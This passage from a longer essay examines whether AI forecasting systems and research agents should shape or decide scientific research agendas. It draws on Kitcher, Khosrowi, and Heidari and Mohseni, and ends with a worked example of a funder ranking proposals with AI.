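OpenAI also had its own reason for posing the problems. TechSpot reports that OpenAI says it needs to keep evaluating its models on mathematics and other sciences to speed up the development of research tools. It gave this reason when it declined an advisory group of mathematicians' request that AI developers stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical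 research.

The two sides can agree on every proof, since a theorem is just as true if a company used it to test a product. Weber's Chinese reader could likewise accept a correct argument without sharing the interests behind it. The two sides disagree about what makes a problem worth giving to a machine. Someone who mainly wants to measure a model's ability has reason to pose thousands of hard problems at once. A mathematician who wants people to understand a subject might prefer to pose fewer, or to leave some for students.

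### The Genesis Mission

In late 2025 the US Department of Energy announced the Genesis Mission, which will connect supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies across the national laboratories. The department wants to double scientific productivity within ten years, partly by using AI agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and suggest next steps. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that such infrastructure carries the agenda its institutions had when they built it.

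Jeannot writes that Genesis focuses on energy, materials, biology and physics relevant to defence, and leaves out climate science. Jeannot thinks the omission was deliberate, because the administration behind Genesis had downgraded climate research. The essay cites the department's published list of challenges but does not go through it item by item, so the omission is Jeannot's reading of the programme. Work on a related subject such as the power grid could still include some climate research. Showing that the omission was deliberate would require further evidence, such as records of how officials drew up the list.

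The wider argument does not depend on climate science. Governments have always paid for research they wanted, but thousands of scientists also followed their own curiosity, and Jeannot points out that penicillin was not in any research plan. If most research came to depend on a few large AI systems, questions outside those systems' priorities would be slower to study, less visible and harder to fund, even if nobody forbade them. Jeannot adds that private partners, including Nvidia and OpenAI, have an interest in steering science toward profitable questions that computers can handle.

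Jeannot expects the infrastructure to constrain later governments as well. This seems more likely for laboratories and data than for computers. New officials could quickly reassign a supercomputer, which can simulate the climate as readily as it simulates a reactor. They would find it harder to convert an automated laboratory built to test materials, or to make up for years in which nobody collected data on other subjects.

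An elected government that chooses energy over climate research is setting public goals, as Betz thinks legitimate institutions should. Voters and scientists can object to a priority on a published list, but they would have more trouble noticing the same priority in a research agent's suggestions. A physicist who asked such an agent for a promising question might get several good ones about materials, with no indication that somebody had decided years earlier which subjects the agent would know most about.

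## Whether forecasting important research replaces judging it

Scientists leave a record of what they study and which results others use. If an AI system could learn from that record which questions will become important, a funder could follow its forecasts without arguing about what makes a question important. Several groups have built such systems, and some forecast well. But each forecasts something people can count, such as citations, and a high count may not mean the research was worth doing.

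### What the systems predict

The Science4Cast benchmark tests whether a program can predict which ideas researchers will newly combine. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, extracted about 64,000 concepts from 143,000 papers on AI and linked two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both. Competing programs were given the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021, and ranked 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely researchers were to link them. In the best results, a pair that researchers later linked ranked above one they did not 93 per cent of the time. For pairs later linked by at least three papers, the figure was 99.5 per cent.

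The 93 per cent figure is less useful for picking topics than it sounds, because researchers link only 1 to 3 per cent of the pairs. If they link 2 per cent, 9.8 million pairs remain unlinked, and on average about 7 per cent of those, or 690,000, rank above a linked pair. A link also shows only that a paper mentioned both concepts, and that paper may have been bad.

Other systems predict citations. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, used 21 million papers to forecast which pairs of concepts, not yet studied together, would later be highly cited. Their model scored above 90 per cent on the same kind of ranking measure in most experiments. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, where one paper in each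 pair had far more citations than the other. Given only titles and abstracts, their best model picked the more cited paper in 82.7 per cent of test pairs. The model had to pick correctly with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would have scored 25 per cent.

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, added information about who has worked with whom. Their model takes random walks through a network of papers, moving from a disease to an author who has studied it, then perhaps to a co-author and a drug that the co-author knows. Researchers are likely to think of the drugs that these walks connect closely to the disease. Two versions of the model used papers published before the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which drugs researchers would test as treatments, regardless of whether the drugs would work. Within a year, 36 and 38 per cent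 of the predicted drugs had entered clinical trials, compared with 10 per cent for a model that used only the content of the papers.

Recent systems try to predict the preferences of experts or institutions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced published articles to short research pitches and asked models, editors and editorial board members which of four journal tiers each article had appeared in. In management research, the best model was right 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 41.6 per cent for a majority vote of the editors and board members. But the model had trained on 4,479 examples of this task, and each pitch had only about three expert ratings.

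Models have done less well at matching experts' opinions of proposed research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched their preferences on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, while the estimated agreement among the researchers was 77 per cent.

### From likely to worthwhile

Khosrowi argues that even an accurate forecaster may be a poor guide to what scientists should study. Nobody can train a program on how much a question deserves work, because nobody has measured that. Developers instead train it on something observable that they hope correlates with worth, such as citations or expert ratings.

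Those stand-ins also correlate with money, visibility and personal contacts. A paper may combine two concepts because a funder paid for the combination, or because two well-connected departments often collaborate. An accurate program has to pick up such patterns, whether or not they relate to worth. Suppose there are 200 questions, half of them well funded and half of them worthwhile, and researchers respond as follows.

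| Kind of question | Researchers study it | Researchers leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Well funded, worthwhile | 45 | 5 |
| Well funded, not worthwhile | 35 | 15 |
| Poorly funded, worthwhile | 15 | 35 |
| Poorly funded, not worthwhile | 5 | 45 |

A program that uses only funding data will predict that researchers study the 100 well-funded questions and leave the others. It will be correct for 160 of the 200 questions, or 80 per cent, but only half of its picks will be worthwhile, which is no better than picking at random. Someone who knew exactly which questions were worthwhile, and predicted that researchers would study those, would be correct only 60 per cent of the time.

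Developers can check for some of these influences. Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same faculty member and, separately, papers on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so their models had learned more than which laboratories or subjects are popular. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove every bias from citations. *PreScience* (2026) acknowledges that grants and institutions influence the course of science, but its benchmark for forecasting AI research leaves them out.

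Developers also have to choose the stand-in for importance, which Khosrowi regards as a value judgment. Gong and colleagues reject citations partly because a journal's prestige inflates them, but their own target is the journal's prestige tier. A farmers' movement might prefer to predict which findings farmers will use. All three targets can be measured, but how well a program predicts them doesn't determine which one a funder ought to care about.

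Krenn and colleagues describe predicting what scientists will work on as a first step towards suggesting what they should work on. Khosrowi's argument ends with the objection that a question can be likely to attract research without deserving it. Weber similarly denied that a historical trend gives anyone a reason to help it along. Moving from prediction to recommendation requires a further premise, for example that scientists' choices, taken together, are usually good.

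Tong and colleagues offer a premise of this kind. They cite the philosopher David Hume, who thought the joint verdict of qualified judges could set a standard of taste, and they treat citations as the scientific community's verdict. This is a reasonable way to judge papers the community has read, but it works less well for undone science, which has no papers to cite. Citations would not have counted the views of the residents who sampled the air near a refinery. Hume also wanted his judges to be free of prejudice, which citations don't guarantee.

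Some evidence suggests that the ideas a research community pursues are better than those it ignores. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published up to 2025, then compared the proposals with papers from 2026. The models' ideas matched those papers only 18 per cent as well as the papers matched one another. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. The reviewers may simply have shared the human researchers' taste, but the result counts against treating every neglected idea as a missed opportunity.

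Sourati and Evans found the opposite when they adjusted their model to look for scientifically plausible hypotheses that no group of researchers was likely to think of. With a moderate adjustment, these "alien" hypotheses scored higher on average than published discoveries, though the scores came from theoretical calculations and databases, not new experiments. The two findings are compatible, since a language model's unusual ideas may mostly be weak even though a search that screens for plausibility can find good ones. Together they suggest that popularity is some evidence of worth, but a funder who relied on it alone would miss good research.

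### When researchers follow the forecasts

Developers produced the accuracy figures for links, citations and drug trials by making predictions from old data and checking them against what had already happened, so the forecasts could not have influenced the research. A correct prediction in these tests shows that the program has learned something about how scientists choose. Once scientists read the forecasts, a prediction can come true because they followed it.

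*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this performative prediction, in which a forecast influences the outcome it predicts and so changes the data that later versions of the model learn from. An example is a forecast that a bank will run short of cash, which leads its customers to withdraw their money.

Khosrowi distinguishes five effects that a forecasting system could have on research. To illustrate them with the 200 questions, suppose that researchers trust the program completely, study the 100 well-funded questions it picked and drop the rest.

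| Effect | What researchers do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Study, perhaps sooner, what they would have studied anyway | 80 |
| Expansion | Study a worthwhile question they would have left | 5 |
| Misdirection | Study a question that is not worthwhile and that they would have left | 15 |
| Foreclosure | Drop a worthwhile question they would have studied | 15 |
| Prevention | Drop a question that is not worthwhile and that they would have studied | 5 |

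The program's accuracy rises from 80 to 100 per cent, but researchers study fewer worthwhile questions, 50 instead of 60. Acceleration also has mixed results, because 35 of the 80 questions were not worth studying.

Real researchers would not follow forecasts so closely. Khosrowi points out that some might avoid a predicted topic because they expect too much competition, which would make the forecast less accurate even if the topic was a good one. But an experiment with AI readers suggests that apparent popularity can strongly influence readers' choices. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, gave 200 AI agents the titles and abstracts of 114 economics articles and asked which they would read in full. Some articles, chosen at random, started with five fake selections. Agents chose these articles 60 per cent of the time, compared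 with 14.45 per cent for articles without fake selections.

A forecaster who had named those articles at random would have seemed remarkably perceptive if the forecasts had had the same effect. But agents in this experiment gave up nothing by adding an article to a reading list, whereas a scientist who follows a bad forecast may lose years. In a separate experiment, Chupilkin compared communities whose agents could see earlier selections with communities whose agents could not. Seeing earlier selections barely changed how the agents ranked the articles, but it reduced the number they collectively chose from 90 to 73.

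Scientists may also adapt their work to the forecasting program. *SciImpact* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for predicting several kinds of impact, warns that if funders or employers relied on such predictions, researchers might choose topics and write papers to raise their predicted impact. It advises against treating the predictions as "normative judgments of scientific merit".

### Forecasts as evidence for a judgment

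A defender of forecasting can grant all this and say that forecasts are meant to inform a funder's judgment, not to replace it. Human reviewers rely on the same stand-ins when a famous journal or a long list of citations impresses them, and they are not very consistent. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which peer reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that authors' rankings of their own papers at a large AI conference predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did.

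Khosrowi replies that automation makes these faults more serious, because one program can repeat the same mistake across a whole field, while the prejudices of different reviewers may partly offset one another. He also grants that a program's faults may be easier to correct than a person's. A funder could train a second program without data on prestige and see how the ranking changed, but a reviewer can't easily disregard what they know about an applicant's reputation.

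The defender is right that forecasts can inform a judgment, since the same forecast can support opposite decisions. Suppose a program correctly predicts that ten laboratories will soon study a certain protein. A company that wants to build on their results has a reason to invest in the subject, while a charity that funds neglected research has a reason to spend its money elsewhere. The forecast is useful to both, but neither could decide what to do from it alone.

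*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software built on this division. The system first scores each proposal on six qualities, including novelty, generality and importance, and a separate part then learns how a particular researcher weighs them. In a test with seven specialists in quantum algorithms, two made opposite choices between the same proposals, although the system used the same proposal scores for both people, so a single forecast of what "the community" prefers would be wrong about one of them.

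The differences between individuals may be small. On a measure that gives more weight to choices people felt sure about, the system scored 0.693 when it adapted to each researcher and 0.680 when it used only its general model of scientific preferences. With seven people and ten test choices each, a gap this small could easily be chance.

Disagreements can also have causes other than values. Baig and colleagues found that some researchers disagreed about whether a technique would work, and that others had misread a proposal. Agreement was 53 per cent before the researchers discussed their scores in pairs, and 68 per cent afterwards for the preferences they felt strongly about. To get a reliable standard, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can recognise a clearly better proposal,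 but it removes many of the close choices on which a funder would most want help.

### An experiment with sham forecasts

Khosrowi calls for simulations and experiments to find out how forecasting systems steer research. An experiment could distinguish good steering from self-fulfilling prediction by comparing a program's picks with sham forecasts (questions drawn at random). The organisers would announce half of each group to researchers and keep the other half secret. As in a drug trial with a placebo, they would tell participants in advance that some forecasts were shams, but not which ones. The results might look like this.

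| Share of questions that researchers study | Announced | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| The program's picks | 60% | 30% |
| Random picks | 50% | 20% |

A developer who looked only at the announced picks would report that 60 per cent of the forecasts came true. The full table shows that announcing a question added 30 percentage points, no matter who picked it, while the program's skill at predicting researchers' choices added only 10.

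To learn whether the program had steered researchers well, judges who did not know where each question came from would assess the finished projects. If 40 per cent of projects were worthwhile in both announced groups, the program would have had influence but no better judgment than a lottery. If the figure was 60 per cent for the program's picks and 40 per cent for the shams, following the program would have improved the choice of research. (Researchers might also have chosen the better questions within each group, so a stricter version would assign the announced questions to laboratories by lot.)

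This design would still miss foreclosure, because it does not follow the questions researchers drop to pursue an announced one. To detect it, the organisers would need to give the program to some research communities and not to others, as Chupilkin did with information about popularity, and compare everything each community studied. Useful results might take ten years in medicine, but perhaps only months in a field with short projects.

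The judges could not use citations as their standard, since announcing a question may attract citations as well as researchers. They would have to say beforehand what counts as a worthwhile result, and a panel of patients might give a different answer from a panel of physicists. The organisers could appoint both panels and publish both sets of ratings. If the physicists rated the program's picks above the shams but the patients did not, a health charity and a physics institute could reasonably disagree about whether to use the program.

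## Whether AI may be given authority over the research agenda

A health charity that adopts a forecasting program still has to decide how much authority to give it. The program could be one adviser among several or decide which projects get funded. Nearly everyone accepts that values may guide the choice of questions, but it takes a further premise to infer from this, as some people do, that only humans may make that choice.

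### What follows from the agreement about values

If a research agenda expresses values, a charity that lets an AI choose its agenda passes the value judgment to the people who set the importance weights, collected the training data or wrote the instructions, which seem to have shaped what Fujimura's agents studied. Some of the judgment may not be traceable to anyone, because the system absorbed it from millions of texts.

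People often delegate value-laden choices. A woman may leave her money to medical research and let her executor pick the projects. The executor has to judge which diseases matter most, and nobody thinks this makes the arrangement improper. Anyone who objects to an AI system doing the same has to argue either that it would judge badly or that it has no right to decide, however well it judges. Better systems could overturn the objection about competence but not the one about authority.

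Khosrowi raises worries about both AI's competence and its authority. He points out that papers seldom state the values behind them, so a system that learns from papers may infer those values badly. It may also fail to foresee a major change in what society wants from research. On authority, he describes, without taking a side, a view that a discovery is significant only because humans played the right part in deciding that it is. This view trivially implies that no machine can decide what is significant, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts it.

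### If science aims at knowledge as such

If science should simply produce as much knowledge as possible, and machines find more efficient routes to it, then perhaps, as Khosrowi says, machines should set as much of the agenda as they can. The speed of computers supports this "knowledge view", and so does the fact that sensible choices by individual scientists can add up to a poor plan.

Kitcher (2001), in *Organizing Inquiry*, imagines chemists who want to discover the structure of an important molecule. One method will probably work and the other is risky. Suppose that ten chemists using the safer method would have a 0.75 chance of success, and six would have a 0.70 chance. Four using the risky method would have a 0.30 chance. If each chemist picks the better method, all ten pick the same one and the community's chance is 0.75. If six use one method and four the other, and the two methods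 succeed or fail independently, the chance is

1 − 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.79.

Kitcher notes that ambition can produce a good split of scientists between methods, because a chemist who wants a prize may move to the less crowded one. But the right number may not move. An AI system, with no career to protect, could calculate that split directly.

The calculation works because the chemists have already agreed on what they want to find out. Kitcher doubts that anyone can extend it to science as a whole. He thinks the significance of a truth depends on context, and people's ideas of what is significant may change between choosing a project and succeeding at it. An instruction to produce as much knowledge as possible does not specify whether the molecule matters more than the number of offside positions in a football league.

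Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, similarly argue that somebody would still have to decide what to ask an oracle that answered every question correctly but never explained its answers. They also think human understanding is an indispensable aim of science, so correct answers that nobody could explain would not be enough. The knowledge view therefore works best within a field whose members agree on what they want to know, and it doesn't help decide how to divide money between fields.

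### If people set the values and AI plans within them

A natural compromise is for people to choose the ends and AI to choose the research that best serves those ends. King holds that AI may optimise an objective it is given but should not decide which objectives humanity pursues. This position resembles Weber's view that science can find means but cannot justify ends. Khosrowi calls it the conditioning view, because the system's recommendations are conditional on human values, and raises four objections to it.

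First, people often discover their values during research. Computer scientists came to worry about bias, fairness and explainability only as machine learning advanced, which then changed what they studied. Suppose a town asks an AI system to plan research into the cheapest way to remove a pollutant from its drinking water. Halfway through, the researchers learn that the cheapest filter produces a sludge that would end up on farmers' fields. Nobody told the system how to weigh clean water against clean soil, because nobody knew they would conflict.

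This objection is decisive against setting the system's values once and never revisiting them. It is much weaker if the system has to stop and ask whenever a new conflict appears, or if people review its objectives at fixed intervals. These pauses slow the work, and somebody has to notice the conflict. If the system has to notice it, it needs some idea of what people might object to.

Khosrowi's second objection is that a system may use values nobody gave it, for instance by favouring subjects that are already well funded. He recommends studying how a system's suggestions change when its developers train it to predict something else. If a charity gets very different suggestions from a system trained on citations and one trained on patients' ratings, it learns that the training target matters. But the comparison won't reveal any hidden values the two systems share.

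The third objection is that researchers who compete for publications and grants have a reason to accept a machine's list and skip the discussion of values. Khosrowi sees no clear way to design institutions that would stop them. This would be a failure by people, but the conditioning view depends on people having that discussion.

Finally, Khosrowi objects that existing systems neither represent values explicitly nor let users ask for recommendations conditional on them. This objection is the easiest to meet. He notes a partial exception, Google's AI co-scientist, which accepts a detailed description of a research problem. But he adds that its agents then review one another's ideas over many rounds, and that further values could enter unnoticed at that stage. Fan and colleagues' software goes further than the co-scientist by learning how each researcher weighs novelty against importance.

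The conditioning view can survive all four objections if people keep revising the objectives and checking the results, which is much more than giving the system its goals at the start. Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, recommends something close to this. Tan, who has built a website where scientists rate research ideas from humans and AI, regards science as a problem of allocating limited money and attention. AI would produce ideas and plans, and scientists would select among them throughout a project. Tan also argues that scientists should do the selecting because nobody can hold an AI system accountable, however good its choices are.

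### Kitcher's ideal deliberation

If accountability is what matters, people need some idea of how to choose research accountably, and Kitcher offers the best-known account. He rejects a simple majority vote on research projects, which he calls "vulgar democracy", because voters who know little about science would favour quick benefits and a few fashionable topics. His model is a family deciding how to spend an evening together. Its members explain what they would like and why, learn about the options, and settle on a plan that nobody finds too unattractive, which might differ from the plan they would have chosen by voting at the start.

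For science, he imagines a more elaborate procedure:

1. Representatives of the different viewpoints in a society learn what each line of research might reveal or make possible, and revise their wishes.
2. They explain these wishes to one another, take the others' needs seriously, and draw up a common list of outcomes, each with a weight. If they cannot agree, they vote.
3. Disinterested experts estimate how likely each project is to bring about those outcomes.
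4. An arbitrator works out which set of projects has the highest expected value at each possible budget, within moral limits the representatives have set.
5. The representatives choose a budget and an agenda, again by vote if necessary.

Kitcher calls science well-ordered if its agenda matches the result of this procedure, its methods respect the moral limits, and people apply its findings as the representatives would wish. An AI system could take over the third and fourth steps without choosing any ends, since those steps consist of forecasting and arithmetic. The representatives form and reconcile their wishes in the other steps.

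### Heidari and Mohseni's election analogy

Heidari and Mohseni argue that accountable people should keep choosing the questions even if AI surpasses human researchers. They assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient at the core tasks of science, so their case does not depend on AI's present faults. In their view, the people affected by research, and the institutions that represent them, should control its goals and priorities, while researchers should control hypotheses, methods and interpretation. They admit that the boundary between these roles is blurred, because deciding how much evidence is enough can involve values.

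They argue that even an AI that understood human values perfectly should not choose the research agenda. Values are not fixed facts, because a community partly decides what it cares about by deliberating. Even a correct choice by the AI would bypass that deliberation. They compare this to an election. If an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the name would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

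The analogy explains why a correct prediction may not be enough. A voter on the losing side has reason to accept the result because she could argue for her candidate and her vote counted equally. A forecast of the same winner gives her no such reason. In Kitcher's example of the family, a perfect predictor could announce the film that everyone would have agreed on. They would see the same film, but the daughter would not have heard why her father wanted to stay in, and next week they would need the predictor again.

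Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher for the idea that deliberation settles what is significant, but he gives them less support than they need. He says explicitly that well-ordered science only has to match the outcome of the discussions he describes, without holding them. He even thinks a real debate across a whole population would probably be a very bad idea, because discussions among real people are imperfect and costly. His later definition, which Jung, Kaiser and Seide quote, likewise requires only that an ideal conversation *would* endorse the choice of problems. A perfect predictor of that conversation's outcome would therefore give Kitcher what he asks for. It would also answer Larroulet Philippi's objection in *Well-Ordered Science* that the ideal is useless as a benchmark because nobody can know what the ideal deliberators would choose.

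*Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (Keren 2013) gives more support to Heidari and Mohseni. It argues that people do not gain liberty or self-government from a decision procedure that never takes place. If the procedure is meant partly to give people self-government, then they have to actually deliberate, as Heidari and Mohseni say.

Keren also limits the argument's reach, because he denies that equality requires everyone to have an equal say over research. People may spend their own money and time on questions they like. Where an answer has no foreseeable use, the choice of question matters most to the scientists who will spend their lives on it. So a mathematician who lets an AI system pick her next problem does not deprive anyone of a vote. The election analogy fits best where public money pays for the research and the results will affect many people. But private funders cannot ignore outsiders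 altogether. Kitcher points out that a decision to study diabetes may mean nobody studies malaria, which affects people far from the society that pays.

### Comparing AI with the present arrangement

An AI system that chose research projects today would replace a process that is already largely undemocratic. Heidari and Mohseni accept that scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from the people affected. According to a review in American Scientist, Kitcher calls this arrangement "external elitism" because scientists make the decisions together with a privileged group of outsiders who have the money.

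Suppose five landowners have always appointed a town's mayor. A pollster who knew exactly whom the residents would elect could appoint a mayor they liked better. The residents could complain that the pollster hadn't asked them, but the landowners don't ask them either, and they choose a mayor who suits the residents less. Anyone who objects to the pollster because elections have authority should first object to the landowners.

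Heidari and Mohseni answer that the faults of current practice are a reason to make deliberation more inclusive, not to replace it. That is right as a long-term aim, but it doesn't help a funder who must choose this year between a small committee and a good prediction of what the public would want. The committee's one advantage is that a minister can question and dismiss its members, and a journalist can ask them for reasons. These forms of accountability are weak, but they are more than anyone can demand of the software itself. A funder can keep them by using the prediction as evidence and leaving the decision to the committee. Keren suggests a similar role for Kitcher's ideal deliberation. If it would reject the actual agenda, that is a sign that something may have gone wrong.

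The prediction would also have to be good, and Kitcher gives an example of how it could fail. Suppose that before the contraceptive pill existed, most women would have preferred one for men, but researchers developed one for women. Its head start then made any male pill look worse in cost or side effects, so women went on choosing the female pill. Kitcher does not claim this happened, but if it did, an AI system that learned women's preferences from their purchases would conclude that they had wanted the female pill all along. To discover the mistake, somebody would have to ask women which pill they would choose if both were equally good.

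AI might make it easier to hold real public deliberation about research. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that developers should build systems for informed and inclusive public discussion and judge them by how well they support it. It also calls for research into sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users, and into ways of challenging people constructively. If such systems worked, they would weaken Kitcher's practical reason for leaving the deliberation imaginary. But the paper also calls for researchers to develop ways of measuring the quality of AI-assisted deliberation, so it is too early to assume that the systems would help.

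### A funder that ranks proposals with AI

Funders are already considering such tools. The Research on Research Institute's *AI is changing research funding* describes data-driven tools as becoming central to how research is funded and assessed, from peer review to grant selection. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025) offers funders guidance, developed with 13 funding organisations, on using AI responsibly.

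Suppose a public health funder has money for two more grants and must choose among four proposals of equal cost. An AI system scores each proposal from 0 to 10 on how many patients it would help, how neglected those patients are, and how much it would add to scientific understanding.

| Proposal | Patients helped | Neglect | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria vaccine | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Rare childhood disease | 2 | 9 | 6 |
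| Heart drug trial | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Cell division | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The funder can combine the scores in several ways. In the next table, the quality that counts most has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each.

| Proposal | Equal weights | Patients helped counts most | Neglect counts most | Understanding counts most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria vaccine | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Rare childhood disease | 5.7 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
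| Heart drug trial | 4.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Cell division | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 6.4 |

The malaria vaccine ranks in the top two under every set of weights, so people with any of these priorities can agree to fund it. The other grant goes to the childhood disease, the heart trial or the research on cell division, depending on the weights.

Someone who holds the knowledge view would count only understanding, so they would give the grants to cell division and the childhood disease and nothing to the malaria vaccine. That is an odd result for a health funder, so even on this view the funder needs to state its objective. It also needs evidence that the system chooses better than a human panel. Forecasts can come true because researchers follow them, so the funder should support a few proposals that the system ranked low and have independent judges compare the results. People would need the power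 to reject a recommendation to correct errors, but not to substitute their own priorities.

On the conditioning view, the funder must publish its objectives and weights before it sees the ranking. Otherwise a panel member who likes the heart trial could look for weights that put it first. The funder also needs rankings under several sets of weights. If the other two qualities count equally, the heart trial ranks above the childhood disease once the weight on patients helped exceeds about 0.42, so the panel only has to decide whether its weight is above or below that figure. The funder can look for hidden values by changing the university's name on a proposal and checking whether the score changes. It should also review the weights regularly, because new findings may change what people want.

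Even if the weights are good, accountability requires that patients and other affected groups have a say in setting them. On Heidari and Mohseni's principles, a named person must also answer for each choice, endorse it for reasons she can state, and have real authority to reject the system's advice. If she chooses the heart trial, she can say that it will help the most patients and admit that the children with the rare disease will have to wait. Saying that the system ranked the trial first would not be enough. If she overrides the system, she must do so openly so that people can contest her reasons too.

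Heidari and Mohseni realise that nobody can observe whether a person really chose a question that an AI ranked first, so they want to test whether she can defend it. But an AI can also write a convincing defence, which she may simply repeat. A record of how often the panel overrides the system, and why, would help a little, but a panel that never disagrees may have either examined and accepted every recommendation or stopped reading them.

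They would also let people delegate many routine choices and reserve full deliberation for important ones, such as research priorities. Ranking a single proposal looks routine, but a few hundred such rankings make up the funder's priorities. If several funders used the same system, they could all reject the same kinds of proposal. Heidari and Mohseni ask funders to keep a wide range of questions open, and recommend open or publicly governed models so that a few companies do not decide which questions are easy to pursue.

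All three views give the funder a reason to keep a record of the proposals the system rejected. Suppose the panel has 40 hours to read 400 proposals, or six minutes for each. If the system picks a shortlist of 40, the panel has an hour for each but never sees the other 360. If the panel also reads 20 of the rejected proposals, chosen at random, it still has 40 minutes for each. If one in ten of the rejected proposals had been rejected wrongly, the sample would have a nearly 90% chance of including at least one of them. The panel could then find out whether the system had assessed the science incorrectly or had applied weights that the panel no longer accepts.
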